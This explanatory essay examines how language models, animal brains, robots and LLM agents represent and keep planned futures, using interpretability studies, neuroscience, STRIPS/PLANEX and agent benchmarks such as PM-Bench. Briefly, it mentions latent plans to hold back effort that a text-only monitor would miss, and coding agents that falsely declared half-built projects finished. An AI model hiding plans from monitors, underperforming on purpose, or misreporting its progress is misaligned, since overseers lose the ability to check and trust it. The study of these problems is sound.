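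Each network had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its activity also contained information about the other. Models trained in the usual way had 7.6 times as much information about the unwritten correct route as about the decoy when the routes were short, but only 1.45 times as much when they were longer. The unwritten route resembles Haiku's "habit", an alternative that was present but unused, although here nobody intervened to test whether the model could switch to it.

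The method measures shared information but doesn't show whether the model uses it. A model that counted in twos from varying starting points would score well at any distance. The results are good evidence that the amount of information about the future depends on the task, and weaker evidence that the models were planning their routes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise use the measure only for comparisons, not to measure planning directly.

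### What the attention cache keeps between words

A language model stores information between tokens mainly in its attention cache. As the model processes each token, it saves two lists of numbers per layer, called keys and values. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine how much to draw from each earlier token, and the values contain the information it draws. When Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break, information derived from that representation can enter the cache and remain available for the rest of the line.

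Maar and colleagues saw the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 use such a store. Two attention heads attended to the rhyming word and the line break from every token of the second line, but they affected the model's output at only a few places, usually towards the end. In four test couplets, replacing the output of just these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering at the line break.

The plan therefore outlasts the step that computed it. The model never changes an existing cache entry and can only add entries for new tokens, which may outweigh the old ones. The cache mainly saves time. If a program deleted it, the model could recompute the same entries from the text, including the plan, provided nobody had intervened in the meantime. A model that instead looks up the rhyme at the end of the line stores a record of a word already written, rather than a plan. Both the plan and this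 record are closest to working memory, like the Sokoban network's stored plan.

A model can have a plan at the line break without depending on it alone. When Maar and colleagues prevented the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 from attending to the line break while it wrote the second line, it could still rhyme and plan well by using the rhyming word. It failed only when they blocked attention to both. Ma and Rui raise a related doubt. Their patches show that information at the line break can redirect the rhyme, but further tests would be needed to show how much the model relies on that information during normal writing.

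None of these experiments changed the text halfway through a line to see whether the model would revise its rhyme. The nearest evidence comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who forced models to continue after the wrong article or verb. After the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, in effect producing "a accountant". In the animal task, the small models kept the correct number even though it didn't agree with the verb. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to change the number to fit the verb, so after an incorrect "is" they often wrote "1", whatever the correct sum was.

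Hanna and Ameisen found that planned-word features appear simply to represent the word. The features don't mark it as future, and Haiku's "green" feature also responds when "green" is already in the text. The word is part of a plan because the feature is active at a token where the word hasn't occurred, and other parts of the model use the feature to prepare for the word.

### What remains untested in frontier models

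These studies don't show how far ahead the most capable models of 2026 plan, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old and the largest open model tested has 70 billion parameters. The trend in Qwen-3 suggests that larger models plan more, but size isn't a reliable guide, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama made no measurable use of the line break and a much smaller Gemma did.

Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could encourage planning, because the model then has to continue from its own early mistakes. Developers now use this kind of training heavily, but the studies here did not isolate its effect. Nainani and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved planning that the base model already did. Maar and colleagues also found stronger signs of planning after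 instruction tuning.

The studies also looked for plans that end in something easy to name, such as a rhyme, a number or a piece of code. An intention to steer a conversation towards a conclusion, or to hold back effort on a task, has no single word to trace. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could instead trace the causes of a broader pattern of activity, such as the one that produces a refusal. That would show whether a model can keep an unwritten plan over a long task, which a monitor that reads only the text would miss.

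## Planned futures in the brain and the comparison with memory

When a monkey or a mouse is about to carry out a sequence of actions, separate groups of neurons in its prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, represent the separate steps, and all the groups are active at once. These neurons come closer to representing when each action is due than the Sokoban network, which doesn't record the timing of its planned pushes, or a language model, whose features for a planned word don't mark it as future. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose that such groups could work out a plan as well as store one. Much of the evidence for the groups comes from memory tasks, so if the theory is right, the brain represents remembered and planned sequences in the same format.

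### What researchers have recorded

In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) simulated three earlier experiments with monkeys. In the first, monkeys steered a cursor through a maze. Before the cursor moved, some prefrontal neurons were active for a particular movement at a particular step, such as "right" at the first step or "left" at the third. Neurons in the primary motor cortex mainly reflected the monkeys' arm movements.

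In the second experiment, monkeys watched three of six possible targets appear in turn, waited, and then looked at the three places in the same order. During the wait, the prefrontal activity contained three largely independent patterns, called subspaces, one for each position in the sequence. Many neurons contributed to only one subspace, but a neuron can contribute to more than one, so the subspaces are not strictly separate groups of neurons.

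A monkey that repeats a sequence it has just watched might be storing a record of what it saw instead of a plan. The third experiment helps distinguish these possibilities. In one condition, monkeys saw two targets and then received a cue to look at them in either the same order or the reverse. The activity pattern for the first target seen in forward trials matched the pattern for the second target seen in backward trials. In both cases, the monkey was about to look at that target first, so the patterns seem to follow the order of the coming actions, not the order in which the targets appeared. The monkeys could also revise the order, since their activity already favoured the forward sequence before the cue, and a backward cue reversed it.

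Jensen and colleagues also cite two findings from recordings in mice. The groups' activity is correlated in ways that reflect the task's structure, even while the animal rests. As the animal works through a sequence, the representation of each remaining step moves to the group for the next closer time, like an item on a conveyor belt.

### How a network could settle on a path

Jensen and colleagues call their model a spacetime attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after small disturbances. In this network, every neuron is tuned to a particular place and delay. For example, one neuron is active when the agent expects to be in a certain room in two moves, and another when it expects to be there in three.

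The connections between groups for successive delays follow the map of the environment, so two neurons in these groups excite each other if the agent could get from one's place to the other's in a single move. Neurons for different places at the same delay inhibit each other, because the agent can't be in two places at once. The group for delay 0 receives the agent's current location, and each later group receives the rewards available after its delay. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema booking in four, the restaurant's reward goes only to the two-hour group and the cinema's only to the four-hour group.

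Once the network has settled, its activity satisfies

r(δ, i) ∝ exp(βR(δ, i)) × Σⱼ A(i, j) r(δ − 1, j) × Σₖ A(k, i) r(δ + 1, k)

Here r(δ, i) is the activity of the neurons that represent being at place i after δ moves, R(δ, i) is the reward there at that time, and β sets how much rewards count. A(i, j) is 1 if the agent can get from j to i in one move, and 0 otherwise. The first factor favours rewarding places, the second favours places the agent could have reached by then, and the third favours places from which it could continue the plan. The activity within each group adds up to 1.

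Suppose Rob, the coffee robot, is in the mail room, and at each step he can move to a neighbouring room or stay where he is. A large reward will be in Sam's office in two moves, so the group for δ = 2 has settled on the office. A small reward will be at the coffee shop in one move, which triples the activity there. The group for δ = 1 then settles as follows.

| Place after one move | Reward factor | Reachable from the mail room | Office reachable next | Product | Share of activity |
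|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Coffee shop | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Laboratory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Sam's office | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Because of a reward two moves away, Rob heads for the coffee shop instead of waiting in the mail room. A later part of the plan has therefore shaped the next action.

MuZero adds one imagined state to its tree at a time. In the spacetime attractor, each step of the plan has its own group of neurons, and all the steps adjust to one another simultaneously. The world model is stored in the connections, with one copy between each pair of successive groups. This makes planning fast, but it requires a familiar environment, and each extra step needs another group of neurons. Jensen and colleagues suggest that animals use slower, step-by-step search in new environments, and that several attractors could be stacked, with one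 planning in large steps and the next filling in the details.

If two routes are equally good, the network settles on one, though not always the same one. It normally finds the shorter of two unequal routes, but if its activity starts close to the longer route, the activity stays there. The Sokoban network similarly seemed less likely to replan when a shorter route opened than when its own route was blocked.

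Jensen and colleagues compared the attractor with two standard neuroscience models in simulated mazes. One model learns a long-run value for each place, and the other learns how often the agent can expect to visit each place. Both could handle a goal that never moved, and the second could also handle one that changed between trials, but neither could reliably intercept a goal that moved during a trial. Neither model distinguished between the same place at different times. The team also built an agent that computed a value for every combination of place and time, and those values were enough for it to act optimally. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of representing time, but not that a brain would represent it as the attractor does.

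### Networks that learned the same solution

Jensen and colleagues next trained ordinary recurrent networks to see what solution they would find. Each network had 800 units and six moves to collect as much reward as possible in a maze with 16 places. Every place had a random reward between −1 and +1 at every step. Training corrected only the next move, so it didn't directly require the networks to represent later moves. It also penalised high activity and large weights. The networks received the full timetable of rewards during a planning period and then had to act without it.

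Simple probes could read the agent's future locations from the networks' activity. The researchers tested each probe on a starting location absent from its training data, to rule out probes that merely recognised the agent's current surroundings. A probe trained at one moment to read the location two moves ahead also worked at other moments, so the representation had shifted along, as it does in the mouse recordings.

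The networks' connections had also come to resemble the map. The weights between groups for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the maze's permitted moves. The baseline correlation, with other mazes, was 0.72, presumably because all the mazes use the same grid and share many permitted moves.

The researchers used a maze with two routes of similar value and stimulated the activity representing one location on the worse route. Weak stimulation had no effect. Strong stimulation switched the represented plan to the entire worse route, including steps they hadn't stimulated. When the stimulation stopped, the trained networks returned to the better route, whereas the handmade attractor stayed on the worse one. The researchers measured the change in the plan's representation, not in the agent's later moves, so this is weaker evidence of control than redirecting the Sokoban agent.

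A network that stores a map in its connections can plan in more than one environment. Networks given a new maze on every trial learned to represent moves, such as "in two moves, go from this square to that one", instead of places. Information about a wall suppressed the moves that the wall blocked, and the network planned with the rest without changing its weights.

Networks trained only on fixed or moving goals didn't reliably develop explicit representations of the future. Simpler solutions were enough for those tasks and used less activity. Jensen and colleagues accept that many laboratory tasks may also engage simpler mechanisms elsewhere in an animal's brain, in which case researchers would learn little about the proposed mechanism from recordings made during those tasks.

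The theory combines established findings with untested claims.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate prefrontal groups represent several coming steps at once | Recordings from monkeys and mice |
| The steps shift between groups as the animal acts | Recordings from mice |
| Connections between the groups store a map of the environment | The model and the trained networks, with suggestive correlations in mice |
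| The groups settle together on a path to a goal | The model and the trained networks |
| Stimulating a group for a later step changes what the animal does at that step | A prediction |

The theory also predicts that an animal will use different patterns of neurons to represent the future in environments with different layouts, and that the connections between the neurons active in each environment will match its layout. Jensen and colleagues state that existing data don't allow an explicit test of the theory. The monkey recordings show that a plan is present before the first movement, but not how the brain arrived at it.

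### Fixed and shifting slots

Donnarumma and colleagues reach a similar theory by treating planning as inference. Their model starts with beliefs about the starting point, the goal and the effects of actions, and infers the most probable sequence of actions from start to goal. Beliefs about each step have to influence beliefs about the steps before and after it, so the model must represent all the steps at once. On this view, the brain needs to represent a whole plan at once to work it out, not only to remember it.

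The simulations reproduced the main patterns in the three monkey experiments, but the researchers made no new recordings and chose some features of the model to match the existing data. A more informative result is that the activity for the first movement rose fastest, although the researchers had not built that order into the model.

The two models label the steps of a plan differently. In Donnarumma and colleagues' model, fixed slots represent the first, second and third steps throughout, while in Jensen and colleagues' model, the slots represent times relative to the present.

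| | Fixed slots | Shifting slots |
|---|---|---|
| Before Rob moves | First: coffee shop. Second: office. Third: laboratory. | In one move: coffee shop. In two: office. In three: laboratory. |
| After his first move | First: coffee shop. Second: office. Third: laboratory. | Now: coffee shop. In one move: office. In two: laboratory. |

With fixed slots, the same neurons represent the coffee shop before and after Rob visits it, so the brain must separately track how far he has got. With shifting slots, an entry's position shows whether it is still to come, and the brain can always read the next action from the same place. Donnarumma and colleagues suggest that the brain uses both, fixed slots while planning and shifting slots while acting, and cite recordings that fit each half of this proposal.

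They also distinguish the time when the brain holds a belief from the time the belief is about, as roboticists do. In these experiments the two times are only a few steps apart, within a single trial, so the stored plan most resembles working memory. The recordings don't show whether neurons could store an intention this way through hours of unrelated activity. Software agents often avoid having to do this by writing the intention down.

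### Remembering and imagining in people

Research on people has mostly compared imagined futures with episodic memory. Donna Rose Addis and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains in *Remembering the past and imagining the future* (2007). Each volunteer saw a noun for 20 seconds and thought of a related event from a set period in the past or future, such as a week, a year or 5 to 20 years. They pressed a button once they had an event in mind, then filled in the details. The review *Shaping the Space* reports that several regions, including the left hippocampus, were more active for both past and future events than for a control task. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is essential for forming episodic memories.

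Studies of people with brain damage can help show whether a region is necessary for both tasks, which shared activity alone can't prove. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes early cases of patients with severe amnesia who also seemed unable to imagine their own futures. When a researcher asked the patient HM what he would do the next day, he answered, "whatever is beneficial". But this was an anecdote, and two other early patients, KC and DB, had such widespread damage that nobody could trace the difficulty to one region.

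In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested five men whose brain damage appeared to be confined to the hippocampus on both sides, along with ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ. (Hassabis later co-founded DeepMind, which built MuZero.) The men were asked to imagine and describe ten scenes without describing real memories. Seven scenes were everyday settings, such as a beach or a pub, and three were possible events in their own futures, such as the next weekend.

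| Average score | Patients | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness, from 0 to 60 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| References to where things were | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Spatial coherence | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Feeling of being there, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The patients imagined fragmented scenes. They could name things that belong on a beach, but had trouble combining them into one place. Forgetting the task probably doesn't explain this, because a card with the scenario stayed in front of them and the researchers checked that they remembered what they had described. Giving one patient relevant photographs, sounds and smells didn't help him. The patients had the same difficulty with everyday scenes as with future events, so it wasn't specific to the future. Hassabis and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting for both imagined and remembered events, an idea known as scene construction.

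The study was small, and the main scorer knew who the patients were. A second scorer, who didn't know, checked the descriptions from two participants and gave scores similar to the main scorer's.

Schacter and Addis (2007), in *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory*, offer a different explanation, based on the view that episodic memory constructs past events instead of replaying them. According to the review *Time in mind*, their constructive episodic simulation hypothesis is that the main function of episodic memory is to supply details that people can recombine to simulate new events. Someone imagining a friend's wedding might combine the friend's face, a church from a holiday and the music from another wedding. A system that recombines details so freely will sometimes do so wrongly, which would explain the errors that memory makes.

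### Patients who forget the past but can imagine the future

One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy men did, despite severe amnesia. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) report in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* that he had lost half the volume of his hippocampus on both sides. His remaining hippocampal tissue still showed activity in brain scans, as did that of Jon, a man with similar damage and amnesia since childhood. This tissue may be enough to construct a scene but not to recall an event.

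*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* adds another case and notes that researchers dispute whether patients who became amnesic as adults lose the ability to imagine. Cases like HC's are hard to explain under the constructive simulation hypothesis, because people who can recall few past events should have few details to recombine. General knowledge might supply the missing details. For example, someone can imagine a weekend at the seaside from knowing what beaches are like, without recalling any particular visit. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* argues that such knowledge is also an integral part of autobiographical memories, so it may be wrong to treat either remembering or imagining as purely episodic.

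The scans and patient cases suggest that remembering and imagining share many mechanisms, but that neither is simply a form of the other. *Time in mind* similarly describes a common network whose parts specialise by content, with none devoted solely to the future.

### Does remembering need a cause in the past?

The neurophysiologist David Ingvar used the phrase "memory of the future" in the title of a 1985 essay. He proposed that the prefrontal cortex handles programs for future behaviour, and that people can retain and recall these programs much as they recall past events. A memory can be about the future and still come from a past event. If someone decides in the morning to post a letter and recalls the plan in the afternoon, the source of the memory is the morning's decision.

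Whether anyone could remember the posting itself before it happens depends on what remembering requires. In *Remembering* (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher propose a causal theory, on which a person remembers an event only if they represent it fairly accurately, experienced it, and have the representation partly because of a trace the experience left in them. In one example, a painter thinks he has imagined a scene, but his painting closely matches a place he saw as a child. He is remembering the place, without knowing it, if a trace of the childhood experience shaped the painting, but not if the match is a coincidence. An event that hasn't happened can't have left a trace, so on this theory nobody remembers the future, however vividly they imagine it.

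Kourken Michaelian argues in *Mental Time Travel* (2016) that remembering an event does not require a trace of it. On his simulation theory, a person remembers an event when a reliable, properly working system for constructing episodes represents it as part of their personal past. Imagining next week's trip is then the same kind of process directed at the future.

Evidence that memory is constructive supports the theory. Suppose a woman recalls her sixth birthday party, but the cake in her memory comes from a photograph, the garden from later visits and the guests from her mother's stories. If so much can come from elsewhere, Michaelian sees no good reason to insist that something must come from the party itself. A causal theorist can reply that a memory trace left by the party may be essential even if it supplies only part of the content, because without one the woman would be working out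 what the party was like, as a biographer might, rather than remembering it. Michaelian answers that reliability is enough to separate remembering from lucky invention.

Causal theorists also ask what makes her representation a representation of that party. If her fifth and sixth birthday parties were exactly alike, a trace from one of them would determine which she was remembering. A simulation theorist can say that it depends on which party she is trying to represent, just as people can think about next year's party without a trace of it. The causal theorist may respond that next year's party isn't yet a particular event, so people can think only of whatever party takes place.

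Brain scans can't settle which theory is right, because both allow remembering and imagining to use the same brain systems. Seeing a tree and hallucinating one may use much of the same visual system, but only seeing depends on a tree being there. The patients who could imagine but not remember are harder to reconcile with the claim that remembering and imagining are a single process. But a simulation theorist could argue that the same process needs more specific information to reconstruct a real event than to construct a plausible one.

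### Three senses of "like memory"

A planned future can resemble a memory in its storage format and in the process that retrieves or constructs it, but not in its relation to a real event. The claim that a planned future functions like memory can refer to any of these three.

The prefrontal recordings support the claim about a shared storage format, at least for working memory, because similar patterns represent targets to look at after a delay and movements planned through a maze. Artificial systems can also use a shared format. Dreamer's predicted and corrected descriptions have the same form, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same feature for "green" whether the word is planned or already written.

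A separate claim is that memories and planned futures are retrieved or constructed by the same process. Evidence from people partly supports this, but for episodic memory rather than working memory. In language models, the nearest equivalent is attention, which can draw on a planned rhyme stored at the line break much as it draws on a word already in the text. Neither claim depends on settling the dispute between Michaelian and the causal theorists.

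The third sense fails because the causes run in opposite directions. Rob's record of yesterday's delivery exists because the delivery happened. If he delivers coffee tomorrow, the delivery will happen partly because he planned it. If the coffee shop is shut, the plan will be unfulfilled, whereas a record of a delivery that never happened is false. Michaelian's theory doesn't require the past event to cause the memory, but it still requires the memory to represent a past event. An agent can remember making a plan, and therefore what it planned, but it can't remember the planned event until that event has happened.

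## Written plans and delayed intentions in language-model agents

A language model's plan for a rhyme lasts one line, and the monkeys in the prefrontal recordings had to keep their plans for only one trial. Software agents that need an intention to last for hours or days usually write it down. A written plan doesn't fade, people can read it, and another program can take it over. But the world may change after the plan is written, so the agent has to judge whether the plan still applies. It also has to judge whether it is time to act. By 1971, robotics researchers had a good method for judging whether a plan still applies.

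### How Shakey checked a stored plan

The research institute SRI worked on its robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). Shakey's planner, STRIPS, used rules about each action's preconditions and effects to search for a sequence that would complete the task. A second program, PLANEX1, carried out the sequence. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how PLANEX1 chose an action at each step.

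For every point in the plan, PLANEX1 computed a kernel, a minimal set of statements that had to be true for the rest of the plan to work. It computed the kernels backwards. The last one contains the statements that prove the task is complete. Each earlier kernel contains the preconditions of the next action, plus anything the following kernel requires that this action won't bring about. For the coffee robot Rob's clockwise delivery, the kernels would be roughly these:

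| Next action | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Move clockwise to the coffee shop | Rob is in the mail room |
| Pick up coffee | Rob is at the coffee shop |
| Move clockwise to Sam's office | Rob is at the coffee shop and has coffee |
| Deliver coffee | Rob is in Sam's office and has coffee |
| None | Sam has his coffee |

Before each action, PLANEX1 would start at the bottom of this list, find the first kernel that was true, and carry out the action beside it. If somebody handed Rob a coffee as he entered the shop, he would skip the pickup. If his motor stalled in the mail room, the first kernel would still be true and he would try again. If he spilled the coffee on the way to the office, no kernel would be true, and the planner would look for a way to make any one of them true. Returning to the coffee shop would do that, and Rob could resume the old plan from there.

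Fikes worked through a harder example, in which Shakey must push three boxes together. Its world model puts one box in the wrong place, omits another, and shows a closed door as open. While looking for the misplaced box, Shakey finds that the box is already next to one of the others, so PLANEX1 drops the step of pushing it there. At the closed door, PLANEX1 calls for a new plan, which takes Shakey through two other doors. PLANEX1 then returns to the final step of the original plan.

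The same statement often appears in several kernels, so PLANEX1 arranged the kernels in a triangular table and tested each statement at most once per search. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson) called this a triangle table and used it to store plans in a general form that STRIPS could apply to new problems. *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) proposed a robot programming language based on these tables.

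The method depends on the robot's model being accurate, since the model can show a kernel as true when it is false in the building. It also checks only whether the plan would still complete the task, not whether people still want the boxes together.

### How often to reconsider

Belief-desire-intention agents represent what they want to do separately from what they have decided to do. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning, in which an intention, unlike a prediction, commits the agent. Intentions are useful partly because they let the agent stop deliberating about a question it has settled. For example, an agent that has decided to fetch coffee doesn't need to reconsider at every corner whether to deliver the mail instead.

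Once an agent has committed to a plan, it needs a rule for when to reconsider it. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared such rules in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time on deliberation that seldom changed their plans. The cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones.

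The time that planning takes explains much of this. Suppose a route takes ten moves and planning takes as long as one move. A bold agent, which plans only once, needs 11 units of time, and an agent that replans before every move needs 20. The extra nine units are worthwhile only if the route is fairly likely to go wrong. With a test like Shakey's, the agent can check at each step whether the plan still works and replan only when it doesn't. The test has to be fast, though, and proving statements was slow enough in 1971 that Fikes designed the table to avoid repeating any proof.

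### Plans and memories in one list

An agent that uses a language model can write its plans as ordinary sentences, without a formal list of preconditions. An influential early example was *Generative Agents* by Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in which a language model controlled 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character had a memory stream, a dated list of sentences containing observations, plans and reflections, which were general conclusions the model drew from earlier entries.

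The characters needed plans because a model that only picks a plausible action for each moment doesn't produce a coherent day. If the model were asked what a student called Klaus should do at noon, at 12:30 and at 1 pm, it might have him eat lunch each time.

To decide which entries the model should read at a given moment, the program scored them all by one formula:

score = recency + importance + relevance

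Each term ranges from 0 to 1. Recency falls with the time since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance comes from a rating the model gives the entry, and relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation.

Klaus's plan for one morning was to read and take notes for a research paper, at his desk, for three hours from nine o'clock. The model wrote such plans from the top down, first sketching the day in a few large blocks and then dividing the blocks into hours and minutes. Suppose that at ten a friend knocks and suggests a walk. The program adds the knock to the stream and retrieves related entries, with scores that might look like this:

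| Entry | Kind | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the paper from 9 to 12 | Plan | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Klaus cares a great deal about his research | Reflection | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| The kettle is boiling | Observation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The model reads the highest-scoring entries and decides whether Klaus should carry on or respond. If he goes for the walk, it rewrites his plan from ten o'clock onwards.

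Here plans and memories share a format and a retrieval process. None of the three retrieval terms (recency, importance and relevance) measures whether a plan is due or still in force, so a cancelled appointment can score highly on all three. The model has to identify an entry as a future event from its wording and times alone.

The town's Valentine's Day party shows a related weakness. One character started out intending to hold a party, and 12 others received invitations, but only five came. Three of the absentees said they had other commitments. The other four said they were interested, but although they had the invitation in memory, they had not made a plan to go that day.

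### Task lists and plan files

Coding agents write and test software for hours at a time, and a long job produces more text than a language model can read at once, a limit called its context window. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, handles this limit. When the window is nearly full, the program has the model summarise the conversation, then starts again with the summary and the five files the agent opened most recently. The summary is supposed to keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and to drop repetitive output.

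When the program replaces old text with a summary, whether a plan survives depends on where it was stored. A plan file on disk survives word for word, although the agent has to read it again. A plan that appears only in the conversation survives if the summary includes it. The program also removes the attention cache computed from the old text, so a latent plan that the model never put into words, like the rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose at the line break, is lost unless the model can work it out again from the summary.

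Anthropic reported in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) that summaries alone were not enough for projects that ran over many sessions. Some sessions ended with a feature half built, and in later ones the agent saw how much existed and declared the project finished. To prevent this, the agent uses the first session to list everything the software should do, more than 200 items in one example, and marks every item as failing. In later sessions it may change an item's mark after testing it, but may not delete or reword the item. It begins each session by reading a progress file and the record of past changes. Like PLANEX1, it also checks the state of the world before relying on its plan, in this case by confirming that the software still runs.

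OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (October 2025) calls for a plan complete enough that a newcomer could finish the job using only it and the code. The agent must add its progress, discoveries and decisions to the plan as it works. Both companies described what had worked for their engineers, without controlled comparisons, and both products have changed since.

### A simulated week of errands

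Writing an intention in a file keeps it available, but the agent still has to act on it at the right time. Psychologists test this form of prospective memory in people with Virtual Week, a board game in which players go through their days while remembering to do errands. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the game for language-model agents.

The simulated week has seven days and 80 steps. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to continue. It also sees a menu of possible errands and selects any that are due. Some errands depend on an event and others on the time. The menu also includes 74 distractors over the week, and the labels the agent uses to select errands change daily. The clock, the email inbox and nine other sources of information stay hidden unless the agent asks for them. Seven errands have to wait at least until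 the next day, and 11 updates cancel, alter or reschedule others.

The score, F1, penalises both missed errands and unwarranted ones:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

If three errands are due and the agent does two of them, it scores 4/5, or 80%. If it does only one of them and one irrelevant task, it has two misses and one false alarm, and scores 2/5, or 40%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to GPT-5.4, in eight configurations. In one, the agent kept a written to-do list. In others, it received periodic nudges to check the hidden sources, either on a fixed schedule or when it chose to switch the nudges on. In another, three specialist agents advised a coordinator. They also recalculated the results of this last configuration using votes among the specialists instead of the coordinator's decisions.

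| Configuration | Average F1 | False alarms, all models | Errands held over from an earlier day | Errands changed by an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Optional nudges | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Nudges every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| Nudges every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |
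| Coordinator and specialists | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| Specialists, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 17.9% | 38.9% |
| Specialists, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 16.1% | 23.6% |

The last two columns show the share of those errands the agents carried out on time. The best average was 65.1%. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with optional nudges, the highest result in the table. No aid helped every model. Optional nudges raised the smallest Qwen3 from 42.0% to 71.9%, while GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no aid.

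### Where the agents failed

The agents did worst when they had to look for a cue. With optional nudges, they completed 54.7% of the errands that required checking the clock, but only 10.0% of those that depended on another hidden source. Without any aid, the eight models rarely looked, making 106 checks in 640 steps, or about one for every six steps.

Checking more often didn't stop the agents from missing errands. The specialists generated 1,661 checks, yet the coordinator completed only 5.0% of the errands that depended on hidden sources other than the clock. It also missed more than half of the errands whose cue was visible in the scene. Nudges every 30 minutes helped the agents find hidden cues, but the agents also acted on far more errands that weren't due.

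Competing errands caused other failures. In one step, GPT-5.4 had to do one errand prompted by the scene and another introduced on an earlier day, but it did only the one prompted by the scene. A Qwen3 model checked the clock at 11:00 and took the routine medication due then, but did not do another errand that an update had moved to the same time.

The to-do list reduced false alarms but made agents worse at errands held over from an earlier day. The list's format may partly explain why they did worse. It could hold only five items, and agents were instructed to identify each by its current menu label. Those labels changed overnight, so an entry labeled "task_7" could refer to a different errand the next morning unless its short note made clear which errand was meant.

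PM-Bench is easier than ordinary life in one respect, because the menu keeps showing the agent what it might have to do. The benchmark mainly tests whether the agent can tell when to act. All the runs used the same week, so a difference of two or three points between configurations might not appear in another week. Liu and Gabriel report no human scores for comparison.

### Separating the intention from the moment to act

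Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a memory system, Pro-Memory, around the distinction between remembering an intention and recognising an opportunity. It stores each intention with a goal, an optional condition for acting, a note of whether the intention applies once or repeatedly, and links to the observations that support it. It works in four phases:

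1. Formation. The model identifies a goal in what it has just read. It must cite the source, and it leaves the condition blank if the source doesn't state one.
2. Maintenance. The intention stays pending even if nobody mentions it again. Later messages, such as a change of time, become additional evidence without overwriting the original.
3. Initiation. The model compares the linked evidence with the current observation and decides whether to act, check something or wait. It can also conclude that someone has already met the goal or withdrawn it. Only now does it choose a specific action.
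4. Enactment. The program combines this action with whatever else the agent proposes, removes unsupported actions, and deletes a one-time intention once the agent has acted on it.

In one PM-Bench case, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time, and an update then cancelled the call. Two systems that retrieve memories by association proposed the call too early because something related had come up, and one proposed it again after the cancellation. Pro-Memory waited, then deleted the intention. The two failures are what one would expect from a score like the memory stream's, which is higher for relevant memories but doesn't reflect whether a plan is in force.

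Bei and colleagues compared Pro-Memory with several other systems on PM-Bench, including RAG, which retrieves past text that resembles the current situation, and RWM, which uses a separate agent to decide when to give a reminder.

| Model | No added memory | RAG | RWM | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 66.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
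| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 52.0% | 69.1% | 70.1% |

These are F1 scores, but they aren't directly comparable with Liu and Gabriel's because the models are different. The comparison with RWM also needs care because, with the two Claude models, Pro-Memory used an optional feature that learned from the benchmark's scoring at the end of each simulated day. Few deployed agents get such feedback. With GPT-4o on PM-Bench, Pro-Memory ran without this feature and led RWM by about one point.

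When Bei and colleagues made the system discard every pending intention as soon as a new event arrived, the score fell by only about two points with either Claude model. When they replaced the linked evidence with the same amount of recent text, the score fell by 8.45 points with Haiku. On this benchmark, keeping the intention mattered less than having the right evidence when deciding whether to act. This is probably partly because the errand appears in the menu again even if the memory system has dropped it.

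On a second benchmark, agents watched people write and code and had to offer help without being asked. With Sonnet, Pro-Memory missed 6.3% of the opportunities, compared with 24.8% for RWM, but the model that judged the offers still rejected 39% of them.

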